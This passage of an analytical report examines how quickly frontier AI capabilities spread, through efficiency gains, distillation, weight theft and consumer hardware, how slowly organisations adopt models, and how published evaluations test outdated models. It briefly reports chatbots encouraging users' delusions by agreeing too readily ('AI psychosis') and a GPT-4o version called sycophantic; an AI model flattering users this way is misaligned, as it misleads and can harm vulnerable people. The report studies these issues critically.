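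Small developers also have trouble discovering big improvements, because these can look useless in small tests. Copying them is easier, because a leading developer has already paid to find out that they work.

Better data helps small developers more than large ones. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, describes an experiment that paired public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and the newest recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Using both cut it 1.57-fold a year. Anyone can download these datasets. The experimenters warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from almost everything. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates progress at about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held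 fixed.

Other recent estimates are much higher. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. This estimate includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (post-training), which Ho and colleagues left out. The essay acknowledges that the evidence is weak. At 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which the visible changes in design can't explain. Better data and larger scale probably explain much of it.

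The highest estimate is for catching up, and it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to track the least compute that had been enough to reach each level on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. That amount fell 16-fold a year for the median level, and about 60-fold a year in a weighted average of all the levels.

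Readers on LessWrong objected to the method used in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Its estimates for individual capability levels range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, and some are based on only two models. Critics considered Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 so inefficient that later models could easily match them with less compute. When the author excluded both, the average fell to 44-fold a year and the median stayed at 16-fold. The author also accepts that later models may be better tuned to the benchmarks, which would make the fall in required compute look steeper than it is.

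Applied to the $100 million model, without cheaper chips, the estimates give very different costs:

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall per year | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small models, public data and recipes | 1.57-fold | $26 million |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training at frontier scale | 2.1-fold | $11 million |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training | 2.7-fold | $5.1 million |
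| Epoch AI | All training | 10-fold | $100,000 |
| MIRI | Catching up, all training | 16- to 60-fold | $24,000 to $460 |

The last figure is hard to believe, and MIRI doesn't predict it. MIRI forecast only one year, estimating about 20-fold with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold. For planning, threefold a year is a reasonable assumption for a developer that trains a model without help from a stronger one. A developer that is catching up can move much faster because it knows the result is possible and may be able to learn from the leader's model.

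### Training again from nothing

A developer that retrains a model independently needs chips, data and experienced engineers. It fully controls the resulting model, but this route takes the most money and time.

Reproducing a frontier model used to be slow, as GPT-3 shows. OpenAI published a paper explaining the model's design in May 2020, and volunteers formed EleutherAI that summer to reproduce it. By February 2022 the group had released GPT-NeoX-20B, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Meta had far more money, but it didn't release OPT-175B until May 2022, two years after GPT-3, and it gave the full weights only to researchers who applied for them.

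Reasoning models were reproduced much faster, with four months between o1-preview and R1. The recipe was probably a smaller obstacle in 2020 than the lack of hardware, engineering experience and conviction that a copy was worth millions of dollars. By 2024, many companies had all three.

### Recipes and hints

A lab that follows a published method can skip some of the experiments needed to develop it. DeepSeek-V3 used many published techniques, which Barnett catalogues, and a few of DeepSeek's own. Josephson reports that its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours on more powerful H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier.

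Researchers can sometimes copy a frontier system without detailed instructions. Within seven months, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold from little more than an outline of the design of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%, and used about half the compute. The team published on the same day that DeepMind revealed the details of its system.

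Epoch AI compares reproducing a frontier result to running a four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after one had shown it was possible. It has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a rival's model on release day would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they can't be learning everything from other companies. Leading companies also copy followers, which is especially easy when the followers publish their weights.

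### What DeepSeek-R1 cost

In September 2025 DeepSeek reported in the journal *Nature* that R1's reasoning training had cost $294,000. That figure excludes the cost of training DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 started from. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.6 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour and brings the total for both to about $5.9 million.

Even the larger sum leaves out salaries, data, and the earlier research and trial runs. These omissions are large, since AI laboratories spend most of their compute budgets on experiments. The sum also prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them only for the hours it needed, although a company has to secure a whole cluster before it can start. Epoch AI considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated.

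R1 was still efficient. Epoch AI estimates that it took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, a tenfold saving should take about 25 months. R1 came out within weeks of the full version of o1, although the model underneath o1 was probably some months older. DeepSeek was either unusually good at saving compute, helped by other companies' models, or both.

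Creating R1 cost far more than $294,000, including the cost of V3. But V3's weights are public, so the next developer who wants to add reasoning to them doesn't have to pay for V3 again.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on the answers. The student gets finished examples of good reasoning that it would otherwise have had to find by trial and error. (In the original, stricter sense, the student also learns from the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token, which a closed model's customers usually can't see.)

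The copier needs access to the teacher, a reasonably good student and surprisingly little data. DeepSeek made small versions of R1 by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 of its answers, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compares the results on competition mathematics (AIME), easier mathematics (MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA):

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
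|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B student kept nearly all of R1's ability on MATH, the easier mathematics test, but scored about a third lower than R1 on the other two tests. Someone who looked only at MATH would think that distillation loses almost no ability. Small students are especially weak on questions that need a lot of stored knowledge, and they are more likely to do well on benchmarks than on other work.

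Several reasoning models that were very cheap to train came out in early 2025. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere made one of them, s1-32B, by training Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $21 at the price Karpathy paid for nanochat. In scores collected by Epoch AI, s1-32B got 59.6% on the hardest GPQA questions, and OpenAI's o1-mini got 60%. Eleven days later the researchers released a version trained on reasoning from R1 instead, which scored 63.6%.

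A team at Berkeley spent about $450 on a similar model, Sky-T1. Another Berkeley project, TinyZero, spent about $30 training a small model to solve a number puzzle by trial and error, without a teacher model. This reproduced the basic effect behind R1 but not its general ability.

The $21 covered only the last step. Alibaba had already paid to train Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 47% on the same GPQA questions before the Stanford team trained it further, and Google had paid to develop Gemini, the teacher model. As with R1, these earlier costs matter for judging how efficient the researchers were, but not for judging who can repeat the work, because Alibaba gives Qwen2.5-32B away and a Gemini answer costs very little.

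Distillation can also happen on a much larger scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic says this broke its terms of service and regional restrictions, but calls distillation itself a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models.

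MiniMax allegedly accounted for at least 10 million of the exchanges. If each had about 10,000 tokens, MiniMax got 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for its small versions of R1. Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Anthropic's count doesn't measure how much the three companies' models improved, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer.

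Epoch AI tentatively thinks that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, which narrows a tenfold gap but doesn't close it. A model still needs large-scale training by trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task, and the follower has to build the practice environments for that training. Distillation also does little to help a follower surpass the model it distills.

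A leader can slow distillation by delaying a model's release or limiting access to trusted partners, because copiers need the model's answers. Once the model is on general sale, the leader will find it hard to tell a copier from a heavy user. The copy also runs without the leader's filters, so it may be easier to misuse than the original even if it is weaker.

### Hired staff and stolen weights

A company can also hire someone who already knows how a rival's model works. Pilz and colleagues think efficiency gains spread mainly this way now that the leading developers publish so little. A new employee who knows which ideas didn't work can save the company months of failed experiments. But the employee can't bring the chips, the data or the rest of the team, so the new employer still has to train the model.

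Hiring probably favours the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Some researchers leave for smaller companies, as some did from OpenAI to Mistral, but others move to the leading companies, especially from universities.

Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't have to train the model. The thief has to break into the developer's systems once and then needs only enough hardware to run it. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A stolen model is as capable as the original and, like one with open weights, runs without the developer's filters. But the thief doesn't learn how to build the next model, so the copy will fall behind unless the thief can steal again.

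The other methods all take time, and most of them work better after a model's release. A thief can take a model before it is released, and the cost of training then no longer delays the spread of its abilities.

### Frontier results on a gaming PC

Someone who only wants to use a copy doesn't have to train anything. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the frontier with the best open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. The small models trailed by 6 to 12 months:

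| Test | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' preferences) | 12.4 months |

The lag is longest on LM Arena, where people judge the answers, which fits Epoch AI's warning that developers often tune small models to benchmarks. But the small models were gaining 125 points a year there, compared with 80 for frontier models.

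The 5090's memory limits the size of the model it can run. Developers can compress a model to about 0.54 bytes per parameter, so the card has room for about 40 billion parameters along with a conversation of 8,000 tokens. Reasoning models often write more than that. With a 20,000-token answer, the card has room for only about 25 billion parameters, according to Epoch AI's figures, so a user who wants long reasoning has to accept a smaller or slower model.

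Epoch AI had not updated the estimate by the end of October 2026. If the lag is still 6 to 12 months, an ability that first appeared in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, would reach gaming PCs between October 2026 and April 2027. The tests behind the estimate didn't cover hacking, though, and a small model may take longer to learn it.

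## How slowly organisations put available models to use

An organisation can start using a model on the day a developer puts it on sale or publishes its weights. It usually takes much longer to trust the model with work where a mistake could injure someone or cost them a lot of money. A hospital whose doctors use AI to type up dictated notes has adopted AI, but its doctors still decide how to treat every patient.

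### Coding assistants and medical systems

Adoption speed varies widely between fields. Software developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of release, according to Bengio and colleagues. Medical systems that match human experts at diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training for doctors. The coding range starts when a product goes on sale and the medical range when a research result appears, so part of the medical delay comes before hospitals can buy a product.

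Neither range has strong evidence behind it. The source for the coding range is a survey by Liang, Yang and Myers (2023), *A Large-Scale Survey on the Usability of AI Programming Assistants*. In January 2023 they emailed about 10,500 people who had shown an interest in GitHub Copilot or Tabnine, two coding assistants, and 410 replied. Because the sample came from people already interested in the tools, it can't show what share of all developers had adopted them. Copilot had also existed for only 19 months at that point, including its preview.

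The source for medicine is a 2022 Brookings Institution article by Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis on why health care has been slow to adopt AI. The article predates ChatGPT, so the range of three to five years may not hold for general-purpose chatbots.

Other surveys roughly support the range for coding. GitHub opened a preview of Copilot in June 2021 and released it to individuals a year later. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) cites a 2023 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, in which 56% of professional developers reported using Copilot. Stack Overflow may have asked only developers who already used AI tools, in which case the true share was lower. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) reports that 51% of professional developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey used AI every day. AI tools therefore became common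 among developers about two years after the Copilot preview, and about half of professional developers used them daily after about four.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimated from the code itself that by the end of 2024 AI was writing 30% of the functions US developers contributed. The share jumped soon after major releases such as Copilot and ChatGPT. But the study conservatively estimated that AI had increased the volume of contributions by only 2.4%, so even very fast adoption can have a small effect at first.

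Developers adopted these tools even though many didn't trust them. In Stack Overflow's survey, 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI, more than trusted it. They could use it anyway because a programmer can install an assistant without asking many people, run the code it suggests, and delete whatever doesn't work. Most mistakes waste a few minutes. Doctors can't test treatments on patients this way, because they can't simply undo a treatment that goes wrong.

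### Why safety-critical fields wait

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if models improve quickly. They argue that most of AI's benefits and risks arise when people use it, and that several things slow its use in consequential work.

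One reason for slow adoption is the harm that errors can do. A failure in a hospital can kill someone, and testers find it hard to anticipate every situation a complex model will meet. The essay's example is the medical software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. This made the tool look accurate on old records, but a prediction that depends on a doctor already suspecting sepsis comes too late to be an early warning.

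Regulation and liability make that caution a requirement. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict rules for high-risk uses. Doctors also risk malpractice suits and professional discipline if they rely on a bad tool.

Organisations then have to change how they work. Electric motors brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central power station, because owners had put them where the steam engines used to be. The gains came when owners redesigned their factories around production lines, which also required different training and hiring. Much of what a company's staff know isn't written down, so a developer may have to work out how to apply AI in each organisation separately.

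Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence on safety-critical work is a collection of about 50 systems that use statistical prediction to make decisions about people, for example by predicting who will commit another crime. Most of these systems still relied on simple, decades-old methods. Safety is probably one reason, but complex models may also add little when the data fit in a small table.

The sepsis tool also shows a weakness in the argument. It had already reached hospitals when its failure became clear, so slow adoption across a field doesn't guarantee that each system is properly tested before use.

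### Chatbots don't wait for approval

A general-purpose chatbot can reach people without an organisation adopting it first. Even if a hospital bans it from the wards, patients can ask it about their symptoms at home. An agent, a model that can act for its user by running programs or sending messages, can do consequential work as soon as somebody gives it access to their accounts. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more in early 2026.

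*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, accepts that safety-critical fields adopt AI slowly but objects that the essay uses this to understate AI's impact. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) concede part of the point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they note that people had years to get used to the internet while computers got cheaper and connections got faster. New AI abilities now reach everyone at once, so people no longer have that time to adjust.

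Their answer is that "deployment is not diffusion". What matters is how many people use an ability, for how long and for what. Most recent figures support them on this:

| Group | Broad use | Deeper use | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, August 2024 | 40% had used generative AI | AI assisted with 0.5–3.5% of work hours | Knight First Amendment Institute |
| US doctors, 2024 | 66% had used AI | 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis | PBS; Narayanan and Kapoor |
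| German software engineers, published January 2026 | 90% used ChatGPT | 16% used an editor built around AI | *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* |
| Companies, October 2026 | Almost 90% used AI | 6% saw results | Gordon |

The figures for doctors are the most useful, because they cover both low-risk and risky uses within one profession. PBS's *AI in health care could save lives and money but not yet* reports that the share of US doctors who had used AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024, mostly for administrative or low-risk work. Over the same year, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion rose from 11% to 12%. As Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, doctors adopted AI much faster for work where mistakes would do little harm.

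The other rows are weaker evidence. The German figures, from *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026), may partly reflect how new the specialised editors are. The company figures come from Gordon's *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution* (2026). Gordon attributes the poor results to the "org chart", but a company could be using AI for important decisions without seeing any financial benefit.

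All four rows also describe typical users, while the reply concerns unusual ones. Twelve per cent of US doctors is still a large number of people, and an employee can give an agent too much access even if the company hasn't seen results. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay names unreliability as a major barrier to useful agents, but agents have improved a great deal since April 2025. The barrier is now much lower in programming, where a computer can often check the result.

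Ungated use has already produced at least one kind of harm that, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, surprised most observers. This is "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that chatbots encourage by agreeing too readily with their users. It arose without requiring the involvement of a hospital or regulator, or a change in anyone's workplace. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that some widely predicted harms, such as AI manipulating elections, had not appeared by the time they wrote.

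In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects, but they don't treat slow adoption as enough protection by itself. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become better at withstanding harm.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot in Utah tests whether a state can shorten the delay while keeping some of the protection the delay provides. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year trial of an AI system that can issue new acne prescriptions through an app, without an office visit (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

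The system can do very little. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that it treats only adults, only with drugs applied to the skin, and not for severe acne. It looks at photographs of the face and the patient's answers to set questions, then picks from a list of treatments approved in advance. It can't invent a treatment. Doctors supervise it in three stages:

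| Stage | Patients | What a doctor does | When a bad prescription comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approves each prescription | Before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to the 500th | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them | About a day later |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Reviews a weekly sample | Up to a week later, or never if the sample misses it |

(ASCO AI in Oncology describes the second stage as covering 500 patients, which would make it end at the 600th.)

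The stages can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If n patients in a row get a correct prescription, the highest error rate that is still reasonably likely is about

3 / n

at 95% confidence. A perfect first stage would therefore rule out error rates above about 3%, and 500 patients without an error would bring the limit down to 0.6%. A severe reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 would probably not show up in either stage. The list of permitted drugs protects patients from rare disasters better than the reviews do, because a wrong acne cream seldom does serious damage.

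The first stage is also unlikely to be perfect. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If they disagree with 4%, about 16 of the 400 patients in the second stage will get a prescription that the reviewing doctor would have changed. Some of those disagreements will be matters of preference, since two dermatologists can reasonably choose different creams.

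Utah had already tried this approach on more dangerous drugs, but only to continue treatments that a human had chosen. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) describes a system from the company Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions for almost 200 drugs, including antidepressants and drugs that prevent blood clots. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a doctor checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and about 10% of later ones get a safety review.

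ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that in the first months, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals, or 97% after a second doctor looked at them, but considered only 69% of the referrals appropriate. The system seems to err towards caution, which takes up doctors' time but is the safer mistake. Even so, if the 97% is right, doctors still disagreed with about 3 in 100 of the renewals it recommended.

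Utah could move quickly because it suspended some of its own rules. In 2024 the state legislature created an AI office that can waive particular requirements for a limited time. A company must first submit a detailed plan for deployment and safety, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), a reply to the state medical board's concerns about Doctronic. The agency that regulates the industry must also agree to the waiver, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The state stresses that a waiver is not an endorsement of the product.

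Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal requirements, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed FDA review before the pilot began. If it is, the usual wait for approval may still apply.

The Utah design produces more evidence in less time than a wait of three to five years. But its early stages end after a set number of patients rather than a set number of months, so a popular app could complete them in weeks, before slow side effects have appeared.

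### Old models in service

One drawback of waiting is that old systems stay in use. Outsiders can rarely see which model a company is running, so most evidence on how long companies keep superseded models is indirect.

OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. Almost a year later, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using such models on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. One reason was that free accounts had only limited access to them. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which chooses automatically when to reason, and use of reasoning rose sharply. This suggests that many people had kept the default.

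A developer can end that kind of delay overnight, but a hospital can't accept a new model so casually. Suppose it has to spend six months checking each new version. When the developer fixes a dangerous fault, the hospital will run the faulty version for at least another six months, unless it stops using the system altogether. The check protects patients from new faults by exposing them for longer to an old one. (Security updates raise the same problem more urgently, because attackers can read about the fault as well.)

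Public institutions can keep old technology for much longer. Besides the decades-old prediction methods, Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost. These examples suggest that an institution won't necessarily replace a system just because a better one exists. They don't involve language models, which haven't existed for long enough to show the same pattern.

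Old language models can stay in use longest when their weights are public, because no developer can retire them. A company that builds a product on such a model can keep running it for as long as the hardware works, with any faults that later versions fixed.

An older system can have an advantage, because staff who have used a simple system for ten years often know when to ignore it, while a new one will make mistakes they haven't seen before. But long delays also create a large gap in ability. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a general-purpose model that a hospital chose at the start of a three-to-five-year approval would be 42 to 70 points behind the frontier by the end.

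Slow adoption also delays the benefits to patients and customers. Kapoor and colleagues mention resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. If a medical system would save 100 lives a year, a four-year delay means 400 deaths it would have prevented. The delay is justified only if it uncovers faults that would have done more harm, and waiting for a committee to meet doesn't uncover any.

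### Which risks the delay reduces

Slow adoption is most effective at limiting harm from errors in regulated settings, because that harm grows with the number of decisions AI makes. Suppose a diagnostic system gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 cases. A trial on 500 patients will probably harm at most one person, and doctors have a chance to notice. If a country used the same system on a million patients before anyone found the fault, it would harm about 1,000 people. The delay lowers the risk from the deployed system even when the model is no safer than its rivals, as long as somebody uses the time to look for mistakes.

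Misuse doesn't depend on how many organisations have adopted a model. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack has no regulator to satisfy or staff to retrain, so they can start using the model on the day of release. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' security analyses, criminals and government-linked groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. If 1% of a model's eventual users start in the first week, medical errors caused by the model will be close to 1% of their eventual level, but the few people most determined to misuse it may all be in that 1%.

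Private use of chatbots and agents falls somewhere between the two. Most people start using new abilities gradually, which limits how many are harmed early, but nobody checks the system before they rely on it. A low adoption rate in hospitals is very weak evidence of private users' exposure, and even weaker evidence of how many attackers have the same model.

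## Published evaluations describe older models than the ones in use

By the time a paper on an AI model comes out, most users may have moved to a newer one. That would weaken the argument that trailing systems are safer because researchers have had more time to study them. Specialist evaluators test some models before release, but much of the public evidence on how AI performs in medicine, law or education comes from academic papers. Several studies from 2026 measure how old the models in those papers are.

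### How far behind the frontier researchers test

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, compared the models in academic papers with the best ones available at the time. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mention language models or well-known products such as ChatGPT. This gave 112,303 records. A DeepSeek model read the titles and abstracts and kept 18,574 papers in which researchers had tested a named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. The search focused on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, though many papers fell outside these fields. For each paper,

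gap = ECI of the best public model on the test date − ECI of the tested model

If researchers had tested several models, the one with the highest ECI score counted, which keeps the gap small.

The test dates are the weak point because most of them are estimates. Gringras and Salahshoor had the full text of 4,766 papers, and only 18% of these gave a test date. For the rest, they subtracted 180 days from the publication date, roughly the usual time between submission and publication. If the model had not been released by then, they used its release date.

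They could calculate a gap for 12,668 papers, and the median was 10.45 points. (The paper's abstract gives 10.85, but the results section gives 10.45.) In 17% of the papers, researchers had tested the best model of the day. The median depends heavily on the assumed delay:

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap in ECI points | Growth in points per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 6.03 |
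| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

The gap is positive and growing in every row, but its size is uncertain. In the 746 papers that gave a test date and had usable scores, the median gap was only 3.52 points. That figure doesn't depend on an assumption about the delay, but it may not be typical of the other papers, because papers with available full text are less often from 2026 and recent papers have the largest gaps.

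The first row is the most useful to someone reading a paper because it compares nearly all the tested models with the best model on publication day, when readers first see the result. Those models were about 15 points behind.

The gap grew by about 4 points a year, but unevenly. The median gap was 12.6 points for papers from 2023, 2.2 for 2024 and 14.0 for 2025 and later. Many researchers in 2023 tested GPT-3.5 Turbo although GPT-4 was already out. By 2024 most had probably caught up with GPT-4, and then reasoning models widened the gap again. Over the whole period the frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year, and the models in papers improved at roughly two thirds of that rate.

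GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the free version of ChatGPT used in 2023, scores 12.6 points below GPT-4. The median gap of 10.45 points is most of that difference and equals about ten months of progress at 12.5 points a year. The best open-weight models trailed by only 7 or 8 points on average, so many researchers could have tested a stronger model without paying for the most expensive closed ones.

In papers from the first quarter of 2026, the strongest model tested was most often GPT-4o. OpenAI said in January that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it each day, and removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February. Other companies could still build products on GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface (API), and the evidence was up to date for those products.

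### Where the time goes

*When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) measures the age of the models in published evaluations, counted from the release of the newest model in a paper to the day the paper appeared online. The sample has 1,845 publications, mostly journal articles, from January 2023 to November 2026. Each compares general-purpose language models with each other or with a benchmark, a human or some other standard. Some came from four earlier reviews and the rest from new searches.

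The median age was 474 days, or 15.6 months. Gabashvili also checked whether the developer had released a successor in the same line of models by then:

| Year of publication | Median age of newest model | Share published after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 days | 69% |
| 2024 | 482 days | 90% |
| 2025 | 557 days | 92% |
| 2026, to 28 November | 531 days | 97% |

The low age in 2023 is partly unavoidable, since most of the models were new. The trend is also less reliable because the sources changed from mostly reviews in the early years to mostly searches in 2026. A successor isn't necessarily better at the task a paper tests. But the overall share, 91%, is high enough that a reader should assume a newer model exists.

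Most of the delay occurs before peer review. For 545 journal articles, Gabashvili could split the delay at the date when the journal received the manuscript. The median model was already 299 days old by then, and the journal took another 137 days to publish. Among the articles published after the release of a successor to the model they evaluated, 81% had also reached the journal after that release, so even instant peer review would not have published them before it.

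The dates don't show what happened during the 299 days. Researchers may have started with an old model, spent months on the experiments, or sent the paper to other journals first. Preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review, covered models with a median age of 218 days. Those models were newer than the ones in manuscripts submitted to journals, but the difference disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for which model the researchers had tested.

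*Frontier Lag* also probably assumes too short a delay for journal articles, because the 137 days leave only 43 of its assumed 180 for analysing results, writing the paper and resubmitting it after any rejections. The gap on the day of the test was therefore probably smaller than 10.45 points, but a longer delay doesn't change how far behind the model was when the paper came out.

Medical research has the same problem, and it is worst in the most rigorous studies. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, examined 11,628 papers and found that the average age of the newest model in each paper rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. The model was 21 months old in the median randomised trial, compared with 3 months in the median preprint.

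Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag in trials to the choice of model rather than to how long trials take. In 62% of the trials, researchers tested a family of models with no new release since 2023. Among papers on families still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies. The method weakens this evidence by treating each paper as a test of the newest release in the family it names. A trial that spent two years on an early version of GPT-4 would count as a trial of the latest version. Every trial of GPT-3.5 also counts as a trial of a discontinued family, even if GPT-3.5 was current when the researchers chose it.

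### What an old result can get wrong

An old study can understate current models' abilities, including dangerous ones. In CAISI's tests, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved fewer than half as many hacking puzzles as GPT-5.5. Researchers who had tested only V4 Pro would have badly underestimated what models already on sale could do.

The way researchers run a model can hide even more of its ability. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 80.8% of the bugs in a software benchmark with its best settings. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that older models, no tools, no reasoning and simpler prompts could together lower the score to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps in that calculation come from direct measurements, and each of those three involves a change of model, so the exact figure is unreliable. But the settings clearly matter, and only 21% of the papers on models that can reason, among those with full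 text available, stated whether reasoning was on.

Readers may not notice that a study tested an older or smaller model, because 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the model tested. A hospital manager who reads that AI fails at a diagnosis may not learn that the researchers used a small, cheap model from the year before.

An old study can also describe a fault that users no longer face. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that critics had called a version of GPT-4o "borderline sycophantic", and that when OpenAI announced the model's retirement, some users protested that the newer model was cold by comparison. A paper on GPT-4o's flattery published that spring would have described a model that ChatGPT's users could no longer choose. However, its successor may have the same fault, and somebody has to test it to find out.

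Gringras and Salahshoor found that papers with negative conclusions about AI covered models about as far behind the frontier as papers with positive ones. They stress that they measured distance from the frontier, not whether any particular result is wrong. Readers therefore can't account for the lag by discounting only the papers that report failures.

Findings about the limits of a model's ability age fastest. Suppose a paper reports the longest software task that a leading model can complete, and comes out when the model is 474 days old. If the length doubles every 3.5 months, as in METR's recent estimate, the newest models can by then complete tasks about

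2^(15.6/3.5) ≈ 22

times as long. Even at METR's earlier estimate of one doubling every 7 months, the paper would be off by a factor of almost 5. Findings about particular faults can age just as quickly, because a developer may fix them in the next version.

Findings about people, records and ways of testing stay useful longer. Epic's sepsis tool, for example, was flawed because it relied partly on doctors' own antibiotic prescriptions. A much better model trained on the same records could have the same flaw, so hospitals should still check for it. Evidence that a model *can* do something also stays fairly useful, because later models usually can too.

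### What the remedies would cost

The easiest remedy is for researchers to state exactly which model they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI, and want journals to reject papers that omit any of three items: the exact model version, the kind of system the paper makes claims about (such as the frontier or a cheaper model), and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting these takes about two sentences. Editors would still have to enforce the requirement. Medical guidelines already require the version, yet Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that half of the randomised trials did not give it in the title or abstract, though some may have given it in the full text.

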